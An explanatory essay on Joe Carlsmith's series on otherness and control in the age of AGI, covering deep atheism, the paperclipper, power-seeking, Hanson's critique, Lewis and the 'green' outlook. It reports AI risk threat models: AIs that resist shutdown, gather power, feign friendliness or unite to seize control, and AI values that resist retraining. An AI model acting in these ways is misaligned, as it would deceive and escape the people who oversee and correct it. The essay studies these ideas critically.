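# Joe Carlsmith's "Otherness and control in the age of AGI": the essays and their reception

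## What is the series about, and what is "deep atheism"?

*Otherness and control in the age of AGI* is a series of ten essays, with an introduction, by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. It is about how agents with different values should treat one another, and when it is right to seek or share power. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a human can. Carlsmith thinks its arrival will force people to face these old questions in a new form.

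Carlsmith wrote the series while working as a researcher at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a grant-making organisation with a large programme on the dangers of advanced AI. His Open Philanthropy staff profile, *Joe Carlsmith*, lists a doctorate in philosophy from Oxford and research on AI systems that might seek power or deceive their makers. The essays were his own project, and he says in the introduction that he speaks only for himself. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, a post about his move in November 2025 to the company that makes the Claude models, he says he did most of his website writing in his own time.

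The first essay came out on 2 January 2024, and six more followed by 18 January. According to the dates in his podcast feed, *Joe Carlsmith Audio*, the eighth and ninth appeared in late March and the last on 18 June. The ten are:

1. *Gentleness and the artificial Other*, on meeting AIs as fellow creatures, and on the danger of it.
2. *Deep atheism and AI risk*, on mistrust of Nature and of intelligence.
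3. *When "yang" goes wrong*, on how that mistrust feeds a wish for control.
4. *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?*, on the economist Robin Hanson's complaint that people who fear AI want too much control over the future's values.
5. *An even deeper atheism*, on whether the same mistrust extends to other humans.
6. *Being nicer than Clippy*, on the parts of human ethics that deal with living beside people who want different things.
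7. *On the abolition of man*, on C. S. Lewis's charge that shaping the values of later generations is tyranny.
8. *On green*, on an outlook that joins respect for nature and tradition to a pleasure in not being in charge.
9. *On attunement*, on sensing what matters, as distinct from knowing facts.
10. *Loving a world you don't trust*, on what Carlsmith himself believes after all this.

The links between the essays are loose. In a lecture summarizing the series at Stanford on 1 October 2024, Carlsmith called it more a meditation than a linear argument, and wondered whether even people who had read the whole thing knew what it was about. But in the lecture he made a single connected argument. He said that a certain mistrust of the universe encourages people to want control over it, that this wish goes wrong in ways we have seen before, and that there are better responses, which don't require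 pretending that the universe is friendly. The first three essays develop this argument as far as the problems with wanting control.

### AI risk and the paperclipper

Carlsmith uses "AI risk" to mean the risk that AI systems with goals we did not intend cause an existential catastrophe, by killing everyone or otherwise permanently ending human control over the future. In the lecture, Carlsmith credits the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote *Superintelligence*, and Eliezer Yudkowsky with much of the work of popularising the idea. Yudkowsky matters more here. His writings on AI and clear thinking launched the website LessWrong and supplied much of the vocabulary of its readers, who often call themselves rationalists.

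Their case relies on orthogonality, the claim that a mind can combine almost any level of intelligence with almost any goal. Carlsmith gives the example of a chess engine, which will never decide that it ought to help the meek, however good it gets at chess. He also suggests that if having a value just means that one part of a mind sorts states of affairs into kinds, and that this sorting is connected to the mind's behaviour, then an engineer could connect any kind at all, paperclips as well as happiness.

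The paperclipper, or "Clippy", is an imagined AI that turns everything it can reach into paperclips. The paperclips stand for whatever an AI might end up wanting if no one manages to aim it at something worth having. Clippy could reflect on its values as carefully as any moral philosopher, but its reflection would start from paperclips and only settle questions such as whether a bent piece of wire counts as one.

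The danger arises because power helps with nearly any goal, or is "useful for lots of values", as Carlsmith put it on the Dwarkesh Podcast. A paperclipper has reason to gather resources, and to stop people switching it off, even if it bears them no ill will. This is usually called instrumental convergence, because agents with quite different final goals end up wanting the same means.

Carlsmith worries about how readers will use these philosophical essays, and he gives several warnings in the introduction. He insists most on separating opinions of Yudkowsky's philosophy from opinions of how large the risk from AI is. People with very different philosophies, such as fundamentalist Christians, deep ecologists and solipsists, can all object to being killed by a machine. He says that the concrete prediction matters most, and that philosophy can be "distracting candy" for people who would rather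 not look at the technical problem. He also says he is concerned more with the direction in which certain ideas push people who hold them than with where Yudkowsky himself ends up.

This last caveat is fair to Yudkowsky, but it makes the series harder to test, because showing that he rejects some alarming conclusion does not refute a claim about momentum. It seems best to read the essays as conditional claims about where these premises lead if nothing else intervenes.

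### The octopus and the bear

Carlsmith (2024) opens the series, in *Gentleness and the artificial Other*, with what he considers the shortest argument for AI risk, the "second species" argument. According to this argument, AGIs would be like a second advanced species on earth, more powerful than humans, and that's scary. He knows the argument is nowhere near airtight. If AIs are like aliens, they are aliens we build, which ought to make some difference. He is more bothered by how much the argument leaves out, since it presents a new kind of mind purely as a rival.

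Carlsmith contrasts that with the documentary *My Octopus Teacher*, in which the film-maker Craig Foster dives every day into a kelp forest off South Africa until a wary octopus reaches out and touches his hand. Carlsmith admires Foster's gentleness and says he felt something similar when he first used GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, and wanted to ask it, gently, what it was. He rejects the reply that such a system is "just" statistics or "just" software. He agrees that it is a mistake to see a human face in the machine, but argues that someone who has corrected that mistake still doesn't know what the machine is, and that people who say "just" are expressing boredom more than knowledge. He uses "the Other" to mean a being, or reality itself, that is not oneself, not fully understood and not under one's control. A friend can be an Other in this sense. He would like people to think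 of AIs as possible fellow creatures as well as tools and competitors, and he doesn't think they need a theory of consciousness first.

Foster was in little danger from an octopus, but Timothy Treadwell was in great danger from the grizzly bears he lived among for thirteen summers in Alaska. He filmed them, petted them, and told the camera that he would die for them. He would not put an electric fence around his camp. In 2003 one of the bears killed and ate him and his girlfriend. In Werner Herzog's film about Treadwell, *Grizzly Man*, a man who helped clear the site says that Treadwell behaved as if he were among people in bear costumes. Herzog says he finds no kinship in the bears' faces, only "the overwhelming indifference of nature".

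Carlsmith takes the warning seriously, but he thinks Treadwell was right to see bears as fellow creatures, even though they eat people. He expects it to be harder with AIs than with bears to tell whether they are fellow creatures and whether they are dangerous. Their makers train them to seem human, and some AIs may have their own reasons to look friendlier or more sentient than they are. They also won't have the blank stare that Herzog saw in bears. A superintelligent AI would understand the person in front of it better than any friend or therapist could, and might still be dangerous. People who write about paperclippers tend to describe them as empty machinery, but Carlsmith points out that the argument for AI risk doesn't require this. Whether an AI would kill you is a separate question from whether it is conscious, as it is with an enemy soldier.

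This shows that fear and respect can both be appropriate towards the same creature, which is believable. It doesn't show the stronger claim that gentleness towards AIs is wise.

### Deep atheism, step by step

The next essay, *Deep atheism and AI risk* (Carlsmith, 2024), takes up Herzog's remark about indifference. Carlsmith uses "deep atheism" to mean a basic mistrust of both Nature and intelligence itself, on the view that neither can be relied on to be good. His model of a deep atheist is Yudkowsky.

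If a perfect God made everything, then everything real is fundamentally good, and a believer can trust the world even where the good is hard to see. Carlsmith rejects this view and dwells on the oldest objection to it, suffering. He finds wild animals a simpler case than children, because the standard defence of God traces evil to human freedom, which can't explain why deer burned alive in forest fires millions of years ago. Lewis and the theologian David Bentley Hart answer that fallen angels may be to blame. A shallow atheist gives up belief in God and stops there.

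Many people stop there and go on trusting something else, such as Nature. As evidence that Nature is not benign, Yudkowsky cites wasp larvae that eat caterpillars alive from the inside and old elephants that starve when their last teeth fall out. The wasps are enough to make his point, but the paper he cites for another example doesn't support it. He has written that when the biologist Michael Wade selected beetles for small populations, the adults began eating eggs and larvae, especially female larvae. Carlsmith checked the paper and found less cannibalism among those beetles than in the control group, and nothing about females, though he allows that Yudkowsky may have had another paper in mind.

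Carlsmith sees an argument about priors, or what to expect before looking, behind the examples. Without a God to connect what is with what ought to be, a good outcome is just one particular kind among a vast number of possibilities. If you shake a box of sand, you don't expect a sandcastle. You don't expect anything especially horrible either, because that would also take a particular arrangement, and most arrangements are neither good nor horrible.

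Carlsmith calls this argument far from rigorous and identifies two weaknesses. First, it depends on what you value. If the good is like a sandcastle, a random arrangement of sand is very unlikely to be good. If the good is only the absence of suffering, most arrangements are fine, so an ethics that sounds bleak gives optimistic priors. Second, evidence can override priors. Most arrangements of atoms aren't a car, but that gives someone standing next to a car no reason to doubt that it is one.

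Something similar is true of Yudkowsky's dictum that you are never safe. An honest inquirer can't rule out a hypothesis because it would be awful, and to that extent nobody can trust the world in advance. But that doesn't mean one should distrust it after looking. People can collect evidence about their parents, doctors or government, and some of it will be reassuring. Vigilance also takes effort, a point Carlsmith takes from the writer Kaj Sotala, so the mere possibility of danger can't justify checking everything. Checking a parent's judgement makes sense only if the child is likely to do better. Carlsmith finds Yudkowsky powerful on death and less convincing on the incompetence of everyone else.

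Even if Nature is indifferent, perhaps any sufficiently intelligent mind will work out what is good and pursue it. Carlsmith's response focuses on moral realism, the view that there are moral truths independent of what anyone cares about, and particularly on realists who place those truths outside the natural world. He presents them with a dilemma. If the moral truth has no effect on anything in nature, we have no reason to think that evolution gave us intuitions that match it, and we are no better placed than the paperclipper. If instead reason puts minds in touch with the moral truth, sufficiently intelligent AIs and aliens should come to agree with us about ethics, as we expect them to agree about arithmetic, and the paperclipper should eventually decide to stop making paperclips.

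Few realists would bet on that. More often they say that a clever AI will know what is good but may not care, much as people accept that they should give more to charity and then don't. This position is reasonable, but it gives up the reassurance that realism seemed to offer, because an AI that knows the moral truth and is unmoved by it is as dangerous as one for which there is no such truth. The important question for AI risk is therefore whether understanding alone changes what a mind wants, which is narrower than whether realism is true. Someone who thinks understanding alone doesn't do this has accepted what the deep atheist needs, whether or not they are a realist.

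If neither God nor Nature nor intelligence guarantees anything good, then the good we have comes from what Carlsmith calls hearts, the basic things an agent cares about. Evolution happened to give humans hearts that respond to love, friendship and pleasure, and intelligence is good when it serves such a heart. But then a good future depends on agents with particular hearts having enough power to bring it about. Yudkowsky writes, "Let go of the steering wheel, and the Future crashes". On this view, an AI with the wrong heart being in control would be as disastrous as no one being in control.

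Carlsmith accepts more of this than the tone of the series might suggest. In the final essay he says that giving up trust held in advance of the evidence seems to him clearly right. He agrees about death and the brutality of Nature, though he would decide how far to trust each thing case by case and give less weight to priors. Moral anti-realism, the view that there are no such independent moral truths, is "by far" his best guess. He holds it less firmly than some deep atheists do, and wants humanity to remain able to notice if it is false. At the end of the series he discusses what else one might feel towards a world one doesn't trust.

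In *Notes on deep atheism*, the scientist and writer Michael Nielsen (2025) reports that people tell him deep atheism has nothing to do with atheism, since one could believe in God and think God cruel. Lewis came close to that view after his wife died. Nielsen also observes, correctly, that Carlsmith's essay works through examples and never defines the term precisely. Carlsmith is more precise in his Stanford lecture, where he builds deep atheism from naturalism, on which no perfect being underlies reality, and a form of moral anti-realism. The important part of that anti-realism is that intelligent agents do not converge on the same values as they get smarter.

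Nielsen calls his stance "optimistic cosmism". He thinks the universe may not care about us, but that, surprisingly, it lets small physical systems understand their surroundings and improve them, to the point of building cities where most people are fairly safe. He admits that this optimism would suffer if most civilisations sooner or later invent something that destroys them. His view is a useful corrective to the mood of the essay, but it's less clear that he disagrees with its argument, because he also thinks agents have to make their corner of the universe friendly.

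### From mistrust to control

Carlsmith borrows "yin" and "yang" from Chinese cosmology, though he admits to ignoring much of their traditional meaning. He uses "yang" for active, controlling ways of acting and "yin" for receptive ones that let things be. Yin usually involves trust, because if you care how something turns out and leave it alone, you are counting on whatever else is shaping it. A deep atheist has very little to count on, since other processes aren't aimed at the good and other agents are aimed at whatever their own hearts favour. Carlsmith says in the lecture that the agent whose values are most like yours is you, so on this view you should do the steering yourself.

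Carlsmith's main example in the third essay is "Meditations on Moloch", by the blogger Scott Alexander. Moloch is Alexander's name for competition that nobody coordinates. Whoever is willing to give up something good for a little more power gains an edge, so in the long run the good things disappear. On this view, markets and evolution can't be trusted either. Alexander recognises that putting someone in charge of everything risks a Stalin, but he ends by calling for a "Gardener" over the entire universe, who would optimise it for human values. Carlsmith sees the same tendency in Yudkowsky's view that someone must use AI for a "pivotal act" that stops everyone else from building lethal AI. Yudkowsky's example is burning all the world's GPUs, the chips on which AI runs, though he says he doesn't advocate this and means it only as a rough indication of the power required. Carlsmith wonders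 what else a person with that much power could do.

Mistrust alone does not lead an agent to seek control of the universe. The agent must also want something without limit and want as much of it as possible. Carlsmith points out that an agent whose wants are soon satisfied has little to gain from more resources, and that one whose goals end next year has no use for power after that. He also distinguishes accepting power that is freely available and raises no ethical problems from plotting to become dictator. He considers the claim that AIs will converge strongly on the bad kinds of power-seeking one of the weaker parts of the case for AI risk, but still thinks the risk is "disturbingly substantial".

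If that premise is true, humans and AIs begin to look alike. In the simplest version of Yudkowsky's story, an agent is a heart plus some amount of what Carlsmith calls "oomph", and history is a contest among hearts for oomph. On this account, being a capable agent means being grabby, or wanting everything for oneself, which is the trait that makes it natural to call the paperclipper evil. The humans in the story want the galaxies too, to fill them with happy and curious beings. The AI's only fault is that it has the wrong heart and is better at winning. This version shows the momentum Carlsmith was talking about, but it isn't Yudkowsky's full view. He expects good people to put ethical limits on their ambition, and he thinks it is possible in principle to build AIs without such ambition.

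Most people are wary of anyone who seeks enormous power, and they have reasons to be, including Stalin's rule. Planners have wrecked economies and ecosystems that they meant to improve. Some people who say they want power for the general good turn out to want it for its own sake. Carlsmith says people developed checks and balances, individual rights and pluralism partly in response to such lessons.

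Someone who expects superintelligence to transform the future could reply that the old failures came from ignorance and weakness, which superintelligence would cure, so perhaps the planned economy deserves another try. Even the advice to let a wiser person govern becomes less persuasive. If you and Abraham Lincoln could both become as wise as possible, you would differ only in your hearts, and you presumably prefer your own. Nietzsche also suspected that people condemn power mainly when somebody else has it. These replies weaken the warnings, but they assume a future in which power no longer corrupts and planners no longer make mistakes. Nobody has lived in such a future, and humans with too much power have a bad record.

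Carlsmith doesn't recommend the opposite extreme of letting the strongest force win. Some admirers of unrestrained technological competition, above all the philosopher Nick Land, come close to this view. Carlsmith asks whether they would still cheer if the winners put people in camps, or if the winner were a grey slime that ate your mother. In the lecture, he also says that the potential to justify frightening behaviour doesn't make deep atheism false or AI risk unreal, though he admits that the inference is tempting. His warnings are about what a person should do with the mistrust, not whether its premises are true. He tells the same audience that those premises aren't specific to AIs, since even your mother's values aren't exactly the same as yours.

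## If AI values cannot be trusted with power, can other people's?

The economist Robin Hanson thinks much of the fear of AI is prejudice. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (Quillette, 2023), he calls it "othering": marking out a group as dangerously different and then excluding or dominating it. He expects AIs to arrive fairly gradually, from many competing firms that have to please their customers and pay for the harm they cause. He also expects these firms to build AIs that think and act roughly as humans do, because the AIs will take over jobs shaped for humans. He admits that a coalition of AIs could seize everything and leave most humans dead. But working adults could do the same to retired people today, and he thinks the law and other people's disapproval restrain them more than kindness does, and that they should also fear becoming the next victims.

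Hanson's comparison with retired people is less reassuring than he intends, because workers have retired parents and expect to retire themselves, whereas an AI doesn't expect to become human. In *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*, Carlsmith says Hanson moves too quickly from AIs fitting into the economy to AIs having values like ours. He also doubts that laws protecting humans will hold once AIs have most of the hard power. He rejects the charge of prejudice against silicon, since Yudkowsky and those who agree with him are generally happy to care about the welfare of digital minds. And some differences do justify fear. If your neighbour is willing to murder, you have good reason to keep power away from him.

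A commenter on Carlsmith's essay said Carlsmith had missed part of Hanson's case, that AIs need not unite against humans. Clever people could in principle band together and defeat everyone else, but they don't think of themselves as one side. An AI planning a revolt would have to tell other AIs, and any of them might expose it. This is a gap in Carlsmith's reply, but divisions among AIs protect humans only if some AIs have a reason to side with humans.

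Carlsmith is more sympathetic to what Hanson says about future humans. Hanson argues that competition, chance and new technology have changed human values enormously, that reasoning has played little part, and that values will keep changing. Even without AI, our descendants might want things we would find worthless. Carlsmith suspects Hanson exaggerates, but points out that if Hanson is right, anyone who wants a good future has a reason to control their descendants' values as well, which is the opposite of what Hanson wants.

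Hanson answers that we are glad the ancient Greeks didn't make us more like them. Carlsmith thinks this is the wrong test, because almost everyone would be glad of whatever process gave them their values, even beings who wanted as much suffering as possible. He would instead ask whether the Greeks themselves would be glad, after learning and thinking as much as they wished. If Aristotle would have come to see that slavery is wrong, then preserving slavery forever would have been a mistake by his own standards. Hanson can't say this, because he denies that reason had much to do with the change in values. Carlsmith has the stronger argument, but he admits that he is still uncomfortable with controlling what later people value, and he thinks people who work on AI alignment, the attempt to give AIs the right goals, should be too.

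### Are other people paperclippers?

Carlsmith (2024), in *An even deeper atheism*, asks who isn't a paperclipper. His deep atheist still trusts human hearts. Carlsmith thinks that some common reasons for refusing to trust an AI with the future apply to humans as well. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. Value is fragile. A future optimised for values slightly different from ours could lose nearly all that we care about.
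2. Two measures that agree in ordinary cases tend to come apart when someone pushes one of them to its extreme. This tendency is known as extremal Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when people aim at it.
3. After AGI, some agent will probably push the future to an extreme.
4. Human hearts differ, and reflection may not bring them together.
5. So a future that fully satisfied one person's values on reflection might be nearly worthless to someone else.

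In an invented example of how this could happen, two people, A and B, have resources to split between two goods, x and y. A values only x, while B values x multiplied by y and so needs some of each.

| Split (x, y) | Value to A | Value to B |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| (2, 2) | 2 | 4 |
| (3, 3) | 3 | 9 |
| (100, 0) | 100 | 0 |
| (50, 50) | 50 | 2,500 |
| (90, 10) | 90 | 900 |

A and B rank the three small choices at the top the same way, so an observer who saw only those rankings might think they wanted the same thing. With 100 units to split, A's best choice is (100, 0), which gives B nothing. B's best choice is (50, 50), which gives B 2,500 and still gives A half of A's maximum.

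The result depends on B valuing x times y. If B valued x plus y instead, B would still agree with A about the small choices but would lose nothing when A took charge. How much one person would lose with another in charge therefore depends on whether the first needs something the second would neglect, and you can't learn that from their agreement in ordinary cases.

Yudkowsky's own examples involve losses of this kind. He imagines a future without boredom, in which someone replays a single perfect experience for ever, and another in which nobody is conscious. Carlsmith repeats the researcher Katja Grace's point that these are rather specific ways of being slightly wrong. He also gives a more general argument, that when extreme optimisation searches a vast range of possible worlds, a slightly wrong measure may stop tracking the right one. The world that scores best on the wrong measure would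 then be no better, on average, than a world picked at random. Carlsmith calls this argument imprecise and says that someone still has to explain when and why the wrong measure stops tracking the right one.

Human values may differ enough for this to matter. Some of Carlsmith's friends would accept endless repetition of the best experience, or a life of bliss inside a machine, and Yudkowsky thinks either would destroy nearly all value. Scott Alexander compares moral theories to train lines that share a track through a city and then end in different towns. Classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, agree about a great deal with negative utilitarians, who want only to reduce suffering. But with unlimited power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians might prefer it empty. Selfishness also makes people's values differ, because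 even two complete egoists who want exactly the same pleasures each want them for themselves.

Yudkowsky argues that reality corrects an AI's false beliefs but not its values, so an AI that reflects on its values could end up with almost any values. Carlsmith asks which part of this argument doesn't apply to humans. People do start closer together, with similar brains and upbringings, but nobody has shown that they start close enough to converge on the same values. He calls convergence a "convenient" hypothesis that still lacks a defence.

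The same is true of the idea that they would end up far apart. Carlsmith thinks that a great many people would do much better than paperclips, and he says that the extreme conclusion isn't Yudkowsky's view. If you followed the reasoning all the way, you would trust only yourself, and only as you are at this moment, because a good book or indigestion might change your values. That is a good reason to suspect that something is wrong with the premises.

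Yudkowsky proposes that an AI its makers could aim at anything should be aimed at coherent extrapolated volition. The AI would work out what living humans would want if they were wiser and better informed, and act on it as far as they would agree. This helps somewhat, because it gives everyone a say and doesn't make today's opinions permanent. But it can't create the agreement it relies on, so if wiser humans would still want very different futures, it doesn't settle which future the AI should pursue.

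It is also unclear why the programmers should include everyone else. Yudkowsky's reasons include fairness and not being a jerk. In *Being nicer than Clippy*, Carlsmith (2024) notes that if the programmers care about fairness, their own extrapolated wishes would already reflect it, and if they don't, sharing looks like a mistake by their own standards. He answers that some choices can't be undone. If you stop to ask a genie what to do while your mother is drowning, the genie may tell you that you should have saved her. Similarly, people who take over the world to find out whether they should may learn too late that they shouldn't have.

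### Living with people who want different things

The argument about human hearts uses a very high standard, which is whether you would trust someone to arrange all the galaxies with nobody able to object. Carlsmith concludes that AI risk is partly a familiar problem about the balance of power. Humans have never shared exactly the same values, and they live together partly because checks and balances spare them from finding out what each would do as dictator.

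A reader objected in a comment on Carlsmith's essay that if adding powerful beings with different values made you worse off, ordinary population growth would too. The reader doubted that anyone would be better off in a world of 800 million people than in one of eight billion. This is a good objection to fearing different values as such, but a much weaker one to fearing beings who could overpower everyone else. The reader accepted that AIs could be dangerous if they were warlike or formed a coalition against humans.

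Carlsmith doesn't find the balance of power very comforting, because AI might destroy it. Having many AIs instead of one also wouldn't help much if all the humans are dead and the AIs spend the future fighting over trivial things such as staples and thumbtacks. He thinks protecting goodness takes some power, but not control over everything.

He then looks for guidance in the ways people already deal with those who want different things. Simple utilitarianism doesn't help, because if only total pleasure matters, a sufficiently powerful utilitarian should turn everything into whatever produces the most pleasure per atom. Human bodies are an inefficient use of atoms, so in theory this utilitarian would kill everyone, just as Clippy would, and Carlsmith observes that the difference in their goals wouldn't matter to the victims.

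Carlsmith calls the alternative "niceness/liberalism/boundaries". Niceness requires giving some weight to what others want, for its own sake. Yudkowsky once asked the podcaster Lex Fridman to imagine waking up inside a computer run by very slow aliens who kept something like factory farms. Yudkowsky assumed that Fridman, being nice, wouldn't simply slaughter all the aliens to escape. Carlsmith adds that nice agents would also help others on their own terms when this required little sacrifice. They wouldn't adopt every preference they came across, since some agents are sadists.

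Respecting boundaries means leaving people alone in what is properly theirs, such as their bodies and homes. Carlsmith imagines kind, law-abiding humans who spend their money on paperclips and stack the boxes neatly in their gardens. A utilitarian could think of better uses for the gardens, but a liberal would leave these people alone, as one leaves stamp collectors alone. Liberalism requires people with different values to live under shared rules and deal fairly with one another, but not to want the same future. It also requires force to stop people who break the rules, some of which apply even at home, such as the ban on torturing children.

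Now suppose that the paperclip lovers work harder than everyone else and fairly acquire most of the world's wealth, and that everyone knows they will always respect other people's rights. Most of the galaxies will become paperclips. Carlsmith thinks this would be a catastrophic waste, but he distinguishes it sharply from murder because nobody owns those galaxies yet. Competing for them is legitimate and doesn't justify the force that people may use against an invader. This is probably the most useful distinction in the essay, because "the AIs have the wrong values" could describe AIs that would murder people or AIs that would only compete with them fairly.

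Deciding where the boundaries are is difficult. In the comments on Carlsmith's essay, tailcalled pointed out that parents already decide what their children eat and whether they go to school, so explaining what is wrong with abuse requires an idea of harm as well as boundaries. The commenter also worried that someone could make vast numbers of copies of the simplest being that has rights. Carlsmith concedes that questions about property, taxation and the territory of wild animals are unsettled. He claims only that humans have an ethic of this kind, and that under it, a peaceful person who likes paperclips isn't much of a problem.

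Carlsmith would extend the ethic to AIs that matter morally, and he is unusually open to including ones that aren't conscious. Coherent extrapolated volition gives a say only to humans, but Carlsmith thinks the reasons for including all humans would also apply to any such AIs already living among them. The LessWrong writer Wei Dai replied that humans should keep control until they know what is right, since they can always give power away later. Carlsmith answered that the programmers could use the same argument to keep power from the rest of humanity. Dai thought the cases differed, because small groups have a poor record in moral philosophy and a group that refuses to share power invites conflict. Dai added that including all humans avoids taking power away from people, whereas Carlsmith would be giving AIs power they don't yet have. This last difference is important, but it would shrink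 as AIs gained power of their own.

Sharing power has practical benefits too. In the invented example, if B can resist or has something to offer, A might settle for (90, 10). A gives up a tenth of the best possible result, and B goes from nothing to more than a third of B's best. Carlsmith points out that secure boundaries save resources that people would otherwise spend on fighting, and that tolerant societies attract talent. Many European scientists, including Germans, worked on the American atomic bomb rather than for the Nazis.

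Such bargains usually depend on both sides having comparable power. Yudkowsky expects humans to have almost nothing to offer AIs. Carlsmith thinks there may be important earlier stages when the two sides are closer in power, and he wants to find arrangements that give AIs a reason to work with humans from the start. Steven Byrnes, another commenter, noted that a human who wants allies has to win them over, whereas an AI could make more copies of itself. If so, the benefits of treating others fairly might not last.

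Carlsmith doesn't think this ethic is enough even if everyone follows it. People could obey every law and respect all property while love, joy and even consciousness gradually disappeared. He says preventing this takes agents who care about those things and have enough power to preserve them. So someone has to steer the future to some extent, which brings back the worry about controlling what later people value.

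### Is it tyranny to choose what later people value?

*The Abolition of Man* (Lewis, 1943) began as three lectures in Newcastle in February 1943. Lewis believed in an objective moral law, which he called the Tao, and thought that cultures everywhere had broadly recognised it. He imagined a generation with enough scientific power to decide what everyone after it would value. These "conditioners" would no longer believe in the Tao, so they would have only their own impulses to guide them.

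Lewis's example is a Roman father who teaches his son that it is sweet and fitting to die for one's country. If the father believes this, he is passing on a truth that binds them both, like an old bird teaching a young one to fly, but if he merely finds the belief useful, he is treating his son as a poultry-keeper treats chickens. Lewis concludes that without objective value there can't be "a rule which is not tyranny or an obedience which is not slavery". In *On the abolition of man*, Carlsmith thinks this comes uncomfortably close to describing people who hope to align AI and don't believe in objective morality.

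Carlsmith replies that the danger of having no objective morality isn't evidence that one exists. If the Tao doesn't exist, pretending that it does won't free anyone. Lewis's argument would also apply to far more people than his conditioners. A small child has no settled values for a parent to consult, so a parent who teaches the child to share is partly deciding who the child will be. Carlsmith says that on Lewis's view, people who reject the Tao would have to give up being parents, and probably friends and artists as well.

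He also thinks that Lewis confuses creating a person with altering one. Suppose a boulder is rolling towards a button that will create Alice, who loves paperclips, and you push it towards another that will create Bob, who loves joy. You haven't broken into Alice's house and changed her brain, and Bob is glad to exist. But his gladness proves little, as Carlsmith argued against Hanson. A dictator could fill the future with happy, loyal copies of himself, and Carlsmith accepts that this might well be tyranny.

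The distinction is also only a limited defense for AI developers, because current training repeatedly adjusts an existing network, and Carlsmith thinks the network might at some point come to have values that it wants to keep. Training would then be closer to altering Alice. He thinks it would be permissible to shoot a Nazi with a dart that made him permanently kind, if nothing else would stop him from killing five children. It would be much harder to justify using the dart on a peaceful woman who collects paperclips. Similarly, changing an AI so that it doesn't kill people is easier to defend than turning it into an ideal servant.

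Lewis assumes that the more one generation decides about the next, the less free the next will be. Carlsmith replies with compatibilism, the view that a choice can be free even if earlier causes explain it. Bob will choose joy, as you predicted, but he chooses it for his own reasons, and nobody is forcing him. If you learned today that a powerful being had created you because you would pursue your present goals, you would be as free to quit your job as you were yesterday. This is a good answer to the claim that Bob is a slave, but it doesn't show that you had any right to decide what he would be like, which is a question about power more than free will.

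Lewis's last objection is that conditioners who can remake the sense of duty can't use duty to decide how to remake it. Carlsmith answers that people can judge with the values they already have. Someone who loves joy has an obvious reason not to learn to love cruelty instead, since that would lead to a cruel world. Moral anti-realists can also care whether a person consents to an influence, understands it and is free to walk away. Carlsmith would let a stranger try to change his mind with thought experiments, but not by rewiring his brain. Even if morality were objective, that wouldn't make forced conversion acceptable.

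He concedes that anti-realists still have a harder time explaining how moral persuasion differs from conditioning. If two people disagree about what matters in itself, an anti-realist can't say that argument leads them both to an independent truth. Consent explains some of the difference, but not all of it, because small children and people who don't exist yet can't consent.

Carlsmith doesn't think we can escape the problem by leaving the future's values to Nature. He accepts that doing so is often wise, and that it avoids the domination of one person by another. But Nature produced smallpox, and he doesn't think it has a better claim than people do to decide what later generations will love. People are also part of Nature, so leaving the decision to Nature doesn't leave it to something wholly separate from us.

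## What do "green" and attunement add?

Many people feel that Nature deserves some deference, even if it can't determine what later generations should love. In *On green*, Carlsmith tries to work out what that feeling amounts to. He borrows a scheme of five colours from the card game Magic: The Gathering, which he knows mainly through an essay by the writer Duncan Sabien. In Carlsmith's version, white stands for morality, blue for knowledge, black for power and red for passion. He has no single word for green, but associates it with nature, tradition, family, health, spirituality and, above all, yin. The colours are motives that people mix, so a doctor might be white in wanting to help patients and blue in wanting to understand the disease.

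His model of green wisdom is Ogion, a wizard in Ursula Le Guin's novel *A Wizard of Earthsea*. Ogion once stopped an earthquake by speaking to a mountain, but he lives plainly in the forest with his goats and doesn't use magic to stop the rain. His apprentice Ged wants to learn magic, but Ogion mostly teaches him about herbs. Later, at a school for wizards, Ged learns the reason for Ogion's restraint. The world is in Equilibrium, and a wizard shouldn't change even a pebble until he knows what good and evil will follow.

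### Green-blindness

Carlsmith finds very little green in the two groups that have paid most attention to AI risk. He describes effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, as white, blue and black, and rationalism as mainly blue and black. People in both groups have reasons to be suspicious of green. It has encouraged people to accept death, but if death is acceptable because it is natural, it's hard to say why anyone should cure cancer. It has also encouraged people to leave wild animals to suffer, and Carlsmith says it may have misled them about economic growth, genetically modified crops and nuclear power.

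Carlsmith shares some of these criticisms. He thinks we should hope for far more than the utopia Le Guin once described, which had a modest standard of living, a low, steady birth rate, and people who had learned not to destroy themselves or their neighbours. But he accuses people of "green-blindness" when they notice green's mistakes and assume there is nothing else to notice.

Yudkowsky's short story "The Sword of the Good" reads like an answer to Le Guin. A wizard warns the hero that a Lord of Dark will destroy the Equilibrium and put his own will in its place. But when the hero meets the Lord of Dark, he hears that wizards talk about balance only when they don't want to bother helping the poor. Persuaded, he kills the wizard, whose death the Lord of Dark needs for a spell, and hands over a sword that kills any unworthy person who touches it. The Lord of Dark touches it, survives, and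 casts the Spell of Ultimate Power.

Carlsmith reads the spell as a metaphor for AGI, and the ending alarms him because the hero kills a man on request without asking whether there was another way, and gives unlimited power to someone nobody can hold to account. The sword tests only intentions, and good intentions wouldn't have saved a planned economy. Carlsmith grants that Yudkowsky may have wanted readers to be suspicious, and says Yudkowsky urges more caution elsewhere in his fiction.

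Yudkowsky's fears about AI are partly green too. He expects AIs to change everything too fast and displace what was there before, as an invasive species does in an ecosystem. Carlsmith suggests that several lines of AI safety research are attempts to express a green attitude mathematically. A corrigible AI would let people correct it or switch it off. A low-impact AI would do its task and disturb little else, and a "soft" optimiser wouldn't pursue its goal to an extreme.

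Yudkowsky has largely given up on this work, because almost any goal gives an AI a reason to stay switched on. He and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute tried and failed to find a formula for an agent that would let people shut it down but wouldn't try to cause the shutdown itself. Carlsmith accepts that the idea may be incoherent, but he thinks Yudkowsky treats this failure as stronger evidence than it is. Perhaps their theory of agents had no room for restraint. This is more a hopeful suggestion than an argument, since describing a restrained character like Ogion doesn't show how to build a restrained AI.

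### Respect for trees and aliens

People who don't share the green outlook can usually explain it in their own terms. They may take it as a reminder that we know too little to meddle, that other creatures have rights, or that some things are too strong to fight. Carlsmith thinks each explanation is partly right and leaves something out.

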